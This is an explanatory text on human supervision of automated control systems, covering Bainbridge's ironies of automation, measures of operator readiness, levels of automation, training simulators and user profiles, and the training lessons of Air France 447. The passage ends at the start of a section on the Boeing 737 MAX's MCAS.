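# Training Simulators, Team Interfaces and User Profiles for Operators of Automated Critical Infrastructure

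## How people supervise automated control, and what simulators and user profiles are for

Software flies airliners for most of each trip, holds chemical plants at their set temperatures and pressures, and increasingly advises the people who run power grids and direct air traffic. In each case a human operator stays responsible for the running system, whether a pilot, an air traffic controller, or someone at the desk of a reactor, grid or plant. The operator has to notice when the automation errs, then correct it or take over. Human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, offers several ways to help operators do this. Interfaces can show what the automation is doing and let the operator steer it. Simulators let operators practise and run tests without touching the real system. User profiles store information about an operator, which the system uses to adjust what it shows,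 advises or allows.

Automatic control can mask a developing fault, as in this invented but ordinary case. On a night shift, a control loop holds a chemical reactor at 80 °C by adjusting a cooling-water valve. Over several hours, deposits build up in the cooling pipes, and the same flow of water carries off less heat. The loop compensates by gradually opening the valve, so the temperature display stays at 80 °C. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb and an alarm sounds. The operator, who has not touched the valve all night, must now diagnose a fault that began hours earlier.

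### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that automatic control can hide a failure in just this way, by counteracting the drift that would have revealed it. Its larger argument is about designers. Those who regard operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to engineer them out of the system, but designers make mistakes too, and these later cause operating problems. They also leave operators whatever was too hard to automate, so the operator's job becomes an arbitrary set of tasks, chiefly monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

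Operators need manual skill to take over from an automated system. Bainbridge cites studies in which process operators moved a plant from one output level to another. Experienced operators made few adjustments and brought the output smoothly to its new level, while inexperienced operators made it oscillate around the target. This skill fades without use, especially the sense of when to make a correction and how large to make it, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice. An operator who is out of practice also has trouble interpreting the plant's response, because an unusual reading could result from the fault or from the operator's own poor correction. Operators usually have to take over when the plant is already malfunctioning, which requires more skill than normal operation.

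Knowledge also becomes harder to retrieve when people seldom use it. Operators learn how a plant behaves only by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom teaching without practical exercises is not enough. In 1983, when former manual operators were monitoring the new automated plants, Bainbridge reported a concern that those plants depended on skills that later generations of operators would never acquire.

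Operators also need a picture of what the plant is doing at the moment they take over. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In that time they built up a set of predictions and decisions about what the plant would need next, more than a list of readings. Someone who takes over at an alarm has had no time to do this.

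An operator who monitors the plant can call a supervisor for help, but the supervisor may be out of practice too. Mackworth's vigilance studies (1950) showed that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Automatic alarms therefore have to detect rare faults, and somebody must then notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look broadly acceptable. If the owners automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is doubtful that the same judgement is a useful check on the computer.

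Operators who handle alarms every day get practice on the job. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to intervene.

Bainbridge's remedies in the paper depend on how fast a failure unfolds. A plant that can stop simply and cheaply should shut down automatically. A failure that unfolds within seconds, as in a pressurised-water reactor, needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the plant should not be built. When a failure is somewhat slower, operators can use responses they have practised repeatedly, and when they have several minutes, they can work out what is happening. To maintain operators' skills, Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, where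 managers dismiss that idea, simulator practice. If a person is to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a pace the person can follow, even when another method would be technically better. Researchers now discuss this as automation transparency, meaning how far the interface shows what the automation is doing, why, and where its limits lie.

Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment, and some of the studies it cites favour automation. Ephrath and Young (1981) found that people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the complex environment of a cockpit simulator. Johannsen and Rouse (1981) found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot freed them to think.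 Bainbridge makes a good case that operators lose something when they stop practising, but how much they lose in a given cockpit or plant has to be measured.

### Measuring whether an operator is ready

The out-of-the-loop problem is that a person who has been watching automation takes over more slowly or less well than one who has been controlling the system. The direct measure is takeover time. An experimenter makes the automation fail in a simulator and times how long the operator takes to act, to take the first correct action, or to stabilize the system. An operator who immediately adjusts a valve but makes the temperature swing does well on the first measure and badly on the last, so a takeover time means little without some measure of how well the person then controlled the system.

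Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. In the reactor case, the operator may know that the valve is 90% open but not understand that the cooling is failing, or may understand that but not expect it to run out within the hour. Experimenters test situation awareness with freeze-and-ask probes. They stop the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions such as how far open the valve is and which limit the plant will reach first. Then they mark the answers against the simulator's record. The method can reveal that an operator is reading the displays without understanding them, before anything has gone wrong. But the interruption disturbs the task, and a live plant cannot be paused for questions. Operators also lose marks for not memorising a value when they know exactly where to look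 it up. If Bainbridge was right that operators keep predictions in mind more than raw readings, questions about where the plant is heading should be more informative than questions about its current numbers.

Workload is how much a task demands of the person doing it. The standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, asks the operator afterwards for six ratings between 0 and 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and performance (where a high number means a poor one). In the full version the operator also goes through the 15 possible pairs of these scales and picks from each pair the one that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a scale becomes its weight *w*, and with *r* for the ratings the score is

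workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

Suppose an operator rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 40, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order. The weighted score is 970/15, or about 65. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average, which is about 48 here. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version.

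A low workload score can be a bad sign, because an operator with nothing to do reports little workload and may be the least ready to act. Computer aids can also add work. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath (1980) in which a computer aid worsened the whole system's performance, because the operators still made the decisions and then had to check the computer as well.

### Who decides and who acts

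Automated systems divide work between people and machines in very different ways. A level of automation is how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does without the person. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed that designers rate automation from low to high separately for four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. In the reactor, sensors that log the valve's position automate the first stage, and software that infers from the valve's drift that the pipes are fouling automates the second. Recommending a switch to a standby cooler belongs to the third stage, and making the switch belongs to the fourth. The plant in the example acted on the temperature automatically but did not analyse the drift automatically, so the valve moved for hours without anyone learning what the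 movement meant.

The same authors wanted designers to judge a proposed division of work between people and automation first by its effects on people, namely workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then by factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Researchers disagree about whether more automation makes operators in working control rooms worse at taking over. Jamieson and Skraaning are among those who doubt that models of this type describe operators of complex systems.

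Aviation has a coarser scheme of three levels, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out in a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning. At Level 1, the AI may assist by improving the user's information or suggesting an action, but the user makes the decisions and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, while the user oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority, and either a person monitors it from a distance or nobody is involved.

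Level 2, which the 2024 paper calls human-AI teaming, has two forms. In cooperation (Level 2A), the AI helps the user reach the user's own goal, and the designers divide the tasks in advance. In collaboration (Level 2B), the two work towards a shared goal, keep each other informed and can redivide the tasks as they go. EASA's example of collaboration is a descent in which the AI controls speed, through throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot controls attitude and trim. A task may pass from one to the other, but only one of them handles it at a time. Bainbridge had drawn a similar lesson from Enstrom and Rouse (1977), that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling, and how. Otherwise the two have the same trouble as a human crew that never settled who was responsible for what.

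The scheme is still changing. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, also lists a Level 0 for software that gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. The latest version of the concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 of June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3, and EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the new draft uses the phrase "human-AI teaming" only for Level 2B. None of this guidance is binding, but the agency published a formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in November 2025. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

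EASA's levels define who is allowed to act, but not whether that person is able to. The agency concedes in its conference paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it advises authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. A pilot who has an override but no recent practice fits the definition of Level 2 and is still in the position that Bainbridge described.

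Outside EASA, people use "teaming" more loosely. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a partnership in which humans and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication, and separately defines related terms such as human-machine collaboration and human-autonomy teaming. For control rooms, the most useful definition is a broad one, in which the person and the automation both contribute to a task and each can inform, correct or redirect the other. By this definition, an automated adviser at EASA's Level 1 can be part of a team, provided that the operator has a way to respond to it.

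### Five uses of a simulation

A simulation can serve an operator in several ways, which differ in where the data come from and where the commands go.

| Use | How it works | What the operator can learn | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training simulator | A copy of the controls runs against a model of the system | Handling, diagnosis, rare events that the trainer can set up | Faults that nobody has foreseen; conduct when the danger is real |
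| Sandbox mode | The operator's own tools send commands to a simulation and cannot reach the real system | What the tools do, and what follows from a rash or unusual command | Work with real consequences |
| What-if tool | During live work, software simulates a possible action before anyone carries it out | The likely effect of that action from the present state | Options that nobody thinks to try; whatever the model gets wrong |
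| Replay | The displays show a recorded event again | How the event unfolded and which signs came early | What a different action would have led to |
| Shadow mode | Automation runs on live data, and the system records its commands without carrying them out | Where the automation would have acted differently from the people | How the real system would have responded; takeover itself |

A what-if tool's forecast is only as accurate as the system state it starts from. Engineers often try to keep that state accurate with a digital twin, a simulation that they update with data from the particular system it models. In the reactor case, the operator might use the tool to forecast the temperature over the next half hour. If the twin still models the pipes as clean, it will overestimate the plant's cooling. The tool is therefore least reliable when a fault has gone unnoticed, which is also when the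 operator needs it most.

In shadow mode, the live system follows the people whenever they and the automation disagree. Every later command from the automation then responds to a situation that its own choice might never have produced, so the longer the run, the less the record shows about how the automation would have managed alone. Shadow mode is still an easy way to collect disagreements for experts to examine, and according to the blog post on EASA's June draft, the draft leaves room for such "shadow operations" as a source of real-world data. An operator who mistakes a sandbox on working equipment for the live system will send a real correction to the simulation.

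How closely a simulator must match the real system depends on what it is meant to teach. A simulator has physical fidelity if it looks and feels like the real system, with the same switches in the same places. It has functional fidelity if it behaves like the real system, so that the simulated temperature climbs as fast as the real one would. It has psychological fidelity if it places the same demands on the operator, including time pressure, uncertainty and interruptions. A simulator can have any of these without the others. A perfect replica of a control room may run on a crude model of the plant, while a laptop with an accurate model and an instructor who keeps telephoning may better reproduce the demands of a difficult shift.

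Bainbridge argued that a very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that operators need a high-fidelity one to learn fast, accurate reactions. Still pictures of the control panel are enough for teaching operators to recognise faults that leave a recognisable pattern once the readings have settled. Faults that appear as changes over time, such as a valve creeping open, require a dynamic simulator. Practice at recognising known faults does not prepare operators for unknown ones, which nobody can simulate. If a fault has never happened, engineers may not know how the plant would behave, even if they foresee the fault. Bainbridge therefore wanted training to teach general strategies, using improbable events that the trainer knows about but the trainee may not. Simulator scores alone cannot show whether such practice improves work on the real system, an effect known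 as transfer of training.

### Four kinds of user profile

The simplest user profile is a list of permissions. On a power grid, a trainee's account might show every line and run simulations, while only a senior operator's account can open a breaker. Designers have to think about roles early anyway. EASA's 2024 guidance, for example, asks applicants to list the intended users of an AI system, their responsibilities and the training they should have. Permissions make some mistakes impossible, but they can also shut out the person who needs to act. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) adopt four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, self-control and fitting intentions. A trainee who spots a fault but cannot open the breaker lacks the power to intervene.

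A training record shows what the operator has demonstrated, and when. The course objectives in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) suggest possible entries: the controller issues clearances that resolve traffic conflicts, adjusts them when necessary to keep aircraft apart, and maintains focus as traffic levels vary. Software can use such records to choose the next exercise, and Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, describes adaptive training that draws on data from both training and operations. But operators can lose a skill after it is recorded. Someone who passed an exercise two years ago may have done little but monitor since. Software that selects exercises from recorded weaknesses will also miss any weakness that no exercise has yet revealed.

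Some designers have wanted to fit the display itself to the operator's level, with one version for novices and another for experts. Bainbridge was doubtful because the same person works by reflex at one moment and by slow reasoning at the next, depending on how uncertain the situation is. A display that depends only on overall skill could therefore confuse operators more than it helps them. People also remember better what they have had to think about, so a display that needs no thought might leave the operator knowing less about the plant.

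A working-style profile records how an operator prefers to solve problems. One air traffic controller may separate two converging aircraft by turning one of them, while another may change its altitude. An advisory system can recommend the solution each controller prefers, a match researchers call strategic conformance. Controllers can check familiar advice quickly and will probably accept it more easily, which is dangerous if the habit is bad. A controller who tends to make corrections late would be advised to make them late, and would lose the second opinion that might have exposed the habit. Requiring everyone to use one standard method also has drawbacks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends Bainbridge's irony to training, procedures and design, and argues that the field treats variability in human performance as a liability although few of the field's own solutions would work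 without that variability.

A current-state profile changes from minute to minute. It estimates whether the operator is overloaded, tired or inattentive, from signs such as eye movements or the number of tasks waiting. *Human-automation interaction research* (Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues, 2013) reviews methods for classifying an operator's state and the history of adaptive automation, in which the machine does more or less of the work as the person's needs change. In an experiment by Chu and Rouse (1979), which Bainbridge describes, the computer took over decisions as soon as one other task was waiting if the operator was controlling by hand, or three if an autopilot was in control.

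Sinaiko (1972) observed that people under light loads were willing to let the computer take most of the responsibility for assigning tasks, but overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. A rule that assumes busy people want relief may therefore take work away just when the operator wants to do it. Ephrath and Young noted that people need time to shift between monitoring and controlling, even when they choose the moment themselves. Software that mistakes concentration for overload would force that shift on them in the middle of an emergency.

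## Air France 447 and simulator practice for sudden loss of the autopilot

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Its engines and flight controls worked until it hit the water, but its airspeed measurements failed for about a minute, which caused the autopilot to disconnect. Both pilots at the controls had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, so the accident is hard to reconcile with the expectation that simulator practice keeps operators ready.

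### The accident

*Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigation authority, reconstructs the flight almost second by second from recorders that lay on the seabed for 23 months. At about 2:02 a.m., the captain left the cockpit to rest. Of the two co-pilots who remained, the one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the one monitoring had 6,547. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, in cloud and light turbulence, when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from the pressure of the oncoming air.

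The flight computers detected conflicting speed measurements, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. The flight controls also changed from "normal law", in which software stops the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to an "alternate law" without that protection. The aircraft began to roll to the right. The flying pilot took the sidestick, overcorrected the roll and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. When investigators simulated the same moments with no pilot input, the aircraft rolled slowly but its pitch and altitude changed little.

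Air France's emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed was to turn off the automatic systems, then set a known pitch and thrust. Neither pilot called for it. The monitoring pilot noticed within eleven seconds that they had "lost the speeds" and began reading out failure messages, none of which named the airspeed problem. He also told the flying pilot several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing, to about 38,000 feet.

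The climb led to a stall. A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle up to a maximum and then declines, and beyond the maximum the wing is stalled. To hold level flight, an aircraft needs

*mg* = *K* × *P* × *C* × *M*²

where *mg* is its weight, *K* is a constant for the aircraft, *P* is the pressure of the surrounding air, and *M* is the Mach number, or speed as a fraction of the speed of sound. *C* is the lift coefficient, which rises with the angle of attack until the stall. Climbing reduced *P*, and because the aircraft was trading speed for height, *M* fell too. *C* therefore had to rise. The airspeed shown in the cockpit reflects both pressure and Mach number, and the necessary *C* varies roughly with the inverse square of that speed. It was about 275 knots before the failure and 185 knots about a minute later,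 so level flight would have taken (275/185)², or about 2.2, times the original lift coefficient. The remedy was to lower the nose and accept a loss of height.

At 2:10:51 a synthetic voice began repeating "stall", and it continued for 54 seconds. The flying pilot set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. Neither pilot mentioned the warning. It stopped at about the time the captain returned, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings whenever the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, and the warning could not sound without a valid reading. When the flying pilot later lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice the pilot responded by pulling up, and the warning stopped. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds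 after the autopilot disconnected.

The investigators could only infer what the pilots believed. The flying pilot may have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since many pilots associated the shaking that precedes a stall with excessive speed as well as with a stall. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show which way to steer, kept disappearing and reappearing, and at times it indicated that the nose should go up. The crew had to take over from the automation with very little idea of what had gone wrong, an extreme form of the out-of-the-loop problem.

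The BEA studied thirteen other losses of airspeed readings in cruise, on A330s and the closely related A340s, and found no sign that any of the crews had carried out the emergency procedure. The stall warning sounded in nine of the cases, and interviews and reports from a partly overlapping set of seventeen events suggest that many crews considered it inconsistent with the situation. Yet all thirteen aircraft stayed within their safe limits. On a TAM flight in 2003, which the investigators considered separately, both pilots pulled up when the autopilot disengaged, but they responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down, and altitude varied by less than 600 feet. Trained crews therefore commonly missed the procedure, but it was uncommon for them to hold the nose up through a continuous stall warning.

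### What the crew had practised

All three pilots had done Air France's low-altitude simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season. In the exercise, the three speed sources drifted together, so the computers detected no disagreement and displayed no failure messages, and the crew had to notice that the speed did not fit the aircraft's attitude and thrust. Air France pilots told the investigators that the exercise involved little or no surprise and that everyone expected the decision to use the emergency routine. The crew had practised the right procedure but learned to connect it with different signs from those on flight 447, where they faced a stream of messages, several alarms and an aircraft that was already rolling.

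The co-pilots had practised for stalls in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions when they qualified on the smaller Airbus A320. Those sessions were set at around 10,000 feet, and the trainees knew that the stall warning was coming. The captain's record also included a stall exercise at 33,000 feet, from an Airbus A300 course in about 1990. Recurrent training did not cover stalls, because the procedure was in a supplementary part of the manual that those sessions left out. An Airbus training manual described practice in recovering from unusual attitudes as superfluous, given the protections in the flight controls. Bainbridge's argument applies strongly here, because the automation had made practice seem unnecessary and its protection was then lost in a situation that called for it.

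Low-altitude practice may even have done harm. The standard response was to apply full thrust and reduce the angle of attack, and pilots expected to lose very little height. The engines have spare thrust near the ground, but at 38,000 feet full thrust could not accelerate a stalled A330. The BEA thought the flying pilot might have been aiming for a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees, a value from the procedure for a stall warning just after take-off. It listed the lack of high-altitude training in manual flying and in the unreliable-airspeed procedure among the factors that explained the accident.

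In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and fined each 225,000 euros, reversing a 2023 acquittal, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Prosecutors had argued that the airline failed to train its crews adequately and that Airbus underestimated the severity of the fault, as RTTNews' *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026) reports. Both companies said they would appeal. The court ruled on legal responsibility and left open how much a better simulator session would have helped.

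### Which skills fade

The co-pilots of flight 447 had never practised manual flying at high altitude, so their case provides little evidence of how quickly a learned skill fades. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer studied this by training pilots to proficiency and then keeping them from flying for four months. The pilots' "hand-eye" skills, meaning scanning the instruments and moving the controls, held up surprisingly well, but their mental skills, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, had deteriorated significantly.

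Airline pilots today fly often but leave much of the work to automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots averaging 17,844 flying hours. Each flew parts of an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away) in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots used the autopilot for some of the arrivals and at other times flew by hand, either following the flight director or using only the basic instruments. A colleague in the other seat did routine tasks on request but did not point out anything unusual.

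The pilots' hand-flying was mostly sound. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 4 of 48 cases with the autopilot, 11 of 48 by hand with the flight director, and 7 of 48 by hand without it. These differences were not statistically significant, although an experiment with sixteen pilots could easily have missed a moderate effect. The missed approach was harder. Pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flying conditions and only 2 of 32 in the other, a significant difference. Only two of the sixteen said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off, so most had kept the skill without regular practice.

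Casner and colleagues found that the pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental tasks of navigating and recognising failures than with handling the aircraft. The pilots had to navigate with older radio beacons instead of the flight management computer, which stores and follows the whole route. All sixteen had learned this method in their early training, but none still practised it. Nearly all could tune a beacon, but they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments, by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors that large seem more likely to come from losing track of the next step than from clumsy flying. The experimenters also switched off the automatic failure warnings and introduced three instrument faults, one of which made every airspeed reading in the cockpit wrong in the same way.

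Roughly every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time under autopilot, 11.7% when they flew by hand with the flight director, and 6.9% when they flew by hand without it. Pilots' performance on the mental tasks was associated with how often their thoughts wandered while they used automation. This is consistent with the idea that skills decay when pilots supervise automation inattentively, but does not prove it. The study had no comparison group of pilots who worked without automation and no earlier scores for the same pilots, and those who were weaker at navigation might have found it harder to follow what the computer was doing.

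Even so, the results suggest changing Bainbridge's remedy of a short period of manual control in every shift. Switching off the autopilot while the computer still shows the route mainly exercises the hand-eye skills that fade least. To keep the more fragile skills, a pilot has to work out the position, the next step and whether the instrument readings are plausible without help.

### Measuring transfer

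To find out whether simulator practice improves real flying, researchers can compare two groups of trainees. The control group learns a task entirely in the aircraft. The other group practises in a simulator first, then trains in the aircraft until it meets the same standard. The transfer effectiveness ratio is the number of aircraft hours saved for each hour in the simulator:

ratio = (control group's aircraft hours − simulator group's aircraft hours) / simulator hours

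If the control group needs 10 hours in the aircraft, and the other group needs 6 after 5 hours in the simulator, the ratio is (10 − 6)/5 = 0.8, so each simulator hour has replaced 48 minutes of flying. A ratio below 1 can still save money, because an hour in a simulator usually costs much less than an hour in the aircraft it represents. A negative ratio would mean that the trainees had learned habits in the simulator that they then had to unlearn.

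The ratio normally falls as simulator hours accumulate. Suppose that another 5 hours in the simulator reduced the flying time from 6 hours to 5. The overall ratio would drop to (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5, and the ratio for the extra hours alone would be only 1/5 = 0.2. Early sessions teach what a simulator reproduces well, such as the order of a checklist or where to look for a reading. Most of what trainees then have left to learn depends on features of real flight that the simulator reproduces poorly or not at all. A school that looked only at the overall ratio might keep buying simulator time even after the extra hours cost more than the flying time they saved.

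Nobody can calculate this ratio for an emergency like flight 447's. An experimenter would have to block the probes of real airliners at 35,000 feet repeatedly until all the pilots, including an untrained control group, learned to recover. Real failures are too rare, and differ too much in weather, altitude and crew, for a fair comparison. Researchers therefore train pilots in a simulator and test them there with an unexpected event. These tests can show whether a lesson carries over to a new problem, but not to a real aircraft.

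### Training for surprise

Earlier studies had trouble showing that surprise itself harmed pilots' performance, because some had no control condition and others never checked whether the pilots were surprised. Landman (2017) used a control condition and measured surprise, through pilots' own reports and physiological signs, in an experiment on recovery from a simulated upset, a situation in which the aircraft departs from its intended attitude or speed. Pilots recovered less well when the stall was unexpected. In an interview with PsyPost (2018), Landman described skills learned only in predictable, scripted scenarios as "brittle", because they may fail in an emergency. One pilot in the experiment had expected a different task and had to revise that expectation quickly when the aircraft stalled.

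The follow-up study, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and van Paassen, 2018), tested a remedy in a simulated aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to the participants. One group of ten pilots practised responding to control problems in an unpredictable and varied order, while a control group practised in a predictable way. Both groups then faced a new, unexpected problem. The pilots with unpredictable training used throttle and airspeed more effectively, according to a second PsyPost (2018) article.

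Landman and colleagues explain such results through "frames", the mental structures people use to direct attention and interpret information. A surprise forces the pilot to replace one frame with another. Pilots told beforehand that the rudder will jam already have the right frame, so they practise only the response, while those who have to work out the problem themselves also practise switching frames. On flight 447, the switch would have meant recognising a mass of alarms as a simple loss of airspeed readings.

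The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the groups were small and no one followed the pilots into airline service to see how long the benefit lasted. *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, also from Delft University of Technology, describes an experiment with 21 airline pilots in two groups, who each had half an hour of flying in their training. The paper may well be an earlier account of the same work, so it should not count as a replication. If half an hour of varied practice does help, an airline could add it cheaply, but Landman said it was still unclear whether, and how much, pilots need to be surprised or stressed in training.

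### Simulator levels, new rules and the full stall

Full flight simulators combine a replica cockpit with a moving platform and an outside view. Aviation authorities grade them from Level A to Level D. Levels C and D must move along three axes and rotate about all three, while Levels A and B need only three of these six motions. Level D, which Casner's team used, adds stricter requirements for sound, vibration and the outside view. An experienced airline pilot can complete the training for a new aircraft type in a top-level simulator, so the pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may have passengers aboard.

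Each simulator has to qualify separately. According to the BEA, technicians compare the simulator's behaviour with flight-test data, then an expert pilot flies a standard profile for two to three hours and judges how realistic it feels. The qualification normally lasts a year. In 2009 the reference data covered only the aircraft's known flight envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and attitudes that test pilots had explored. A qualified simulator could therefore show the approach to a stall, including the first vibrations, but was not representative of a developed stall like flight 447's. It also did not show the instructor when it had left the range its data supported.

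The rules on upset training changed after flight 447 and the February 2009 crash near Buffalo of a Colgan Air turboprop whose captain had also pulled up in response to a stall warning. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to train pilots in slow flight, unreliable airspeed, upset recovery and full stalls by March 2019. Airlines in Europe had to add upset prevention and recovery training from 2016. Since December 2019, new commercial pilots there have also needed an advanced course with at least three hours of instruction in a real aeroplane. Pilots now learn to recover from a stall by reducing the angle of attack first, with thrust secondary, instead of trying to lose as little height as possible.

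US regulators also revised their simulator standards in 2016. A simulator for full-stall training needs an aerodynamic model that extends at least ten degrees beyond the angle at which the wing stalls, and the instructor needs a display that shows when the exercise has gone outside the model's valid range. This is an improvement, but much of the extended model is based on engineering estimates and the judgement of pilots who know how the aircraft stalls, because flight tests in this region are dangerous. In tests that Airbus flew for the accident investigation, the pilots considered the shaking at an angle of attack of about 10 degrees strong enough to deter them from going further. Flight 447 spent most of its descent above 35 degrees, far beyond what the newer standard requires. The simulator's moving platform can tilt and jolt the crew, but it cannot keep them feeling heavier or lighter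 than normal for more than a moment, as a long pull or push in a real aircraft does.

For these reasons, a simulator is better suited to teaching pilots to recognise a stall early and push the nose down than to rehearsing an escape from the last three minutes of flight 447. Even training for early recovery needs careful design. If an instructor asks pilots to keep climbing past the stall warning so that they can practise recovering from a deeper stall, the pilots also practise ignoring the warning, and some training specialists fear that they could do the same on real flights.

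### The objection to rehearsed scenarios

Critics of traditional recurrent training say that it teaches pilots to pass the test. Airlines announce the exercises or repeat them every season, so pilots prepare their responses in advance. Inside Science reports that even without an announcement, pilots can often guess the next failure from the pattern of the session. A good score then shows that they can carry out a procedure once they know which one to use. Air France's airspeed exercise fits this criticism closely, and the thirteen other crews suggest that the problem extends beyond one airline.

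The usual reply is evidence-based training, which the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, set out in a 2013 manual. Airlines choose topics using accident reports, flight data and training results instead of repeating a fixed list of failures. A session typically begins with a realistic flight in which instructors assess the crew, followed by practice of particular manoeuvres and then further scenarios to develop the skills that need work. Instructors grade general competencies, such as manual control, problem solving and workload management. Bainbridge made a similar case for teaching general strategies, since nobody can script every emergency. This approach has limits, because a competent crew still needs to know what its aircraft can do. Boeing had not told 737 MAX pilots about MCAS, an automatic function that could push the nose down, before the first of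 that aircraft's two fatal crashes.

Predictable drills are still useful. The BEA wanted pilots to rehearse the first few actions for unreliable airspeed until they became automatic, because a confused crew may be unable to work them out. Repetition works well for this, but variety is more useful for learning when to begin. On flight 447, the response was simple, but it was hard to recognise that it applied. A better exercise would therefore keep the response the same while changing the altitude, the alarms and the moment of failure.

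Evidence-based training also depends heavily on the instructors. The BEA found that Air France instructors had no common standard for assessing cockpit teamwork, so crews could not be compared objectively. A broad grade for "problem solving" could have the same weakness unless instructors practise grading the same performances and check that they agree. Surprise is also hard to preserve. Airbus and Air France managers told the investigators that trainees soon learn what the scenarios contain, so an airline that relies on unexpected events has to keep writing new scenarios.

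## Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic function missing from pilots' training

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), an automatic function, repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false data while the pilots flew by hand, whereas the trouble on Air France 447 began when the automation switched itself off. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and training, so before the first crash airlines did not know their pilots might need to practise for its failure.

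### How MCAS worked

Pilots raise or lower a 737's nose with the control column, which tilts the elevators, hinged surfaces at the back of the horizontal stabiliser. The stabiliser is a larger surface on the tail that an electric motor can also tilt. Adjusting it, known as trimming, lets the aircraft hold its attitude without constant pressure on the column. If the stabiliser is too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull hard on the column to fly level.

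The MAX has larger engines than the previous model, the 737 Next Generation (NG). During development, Boeing found that these engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack, and added MCAS to counter this. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both accident inquiries. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off, the flaps were fully up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on speed. MCAS then trimmed the stabiliser nose-down, and moved it back once the angle had fallen.

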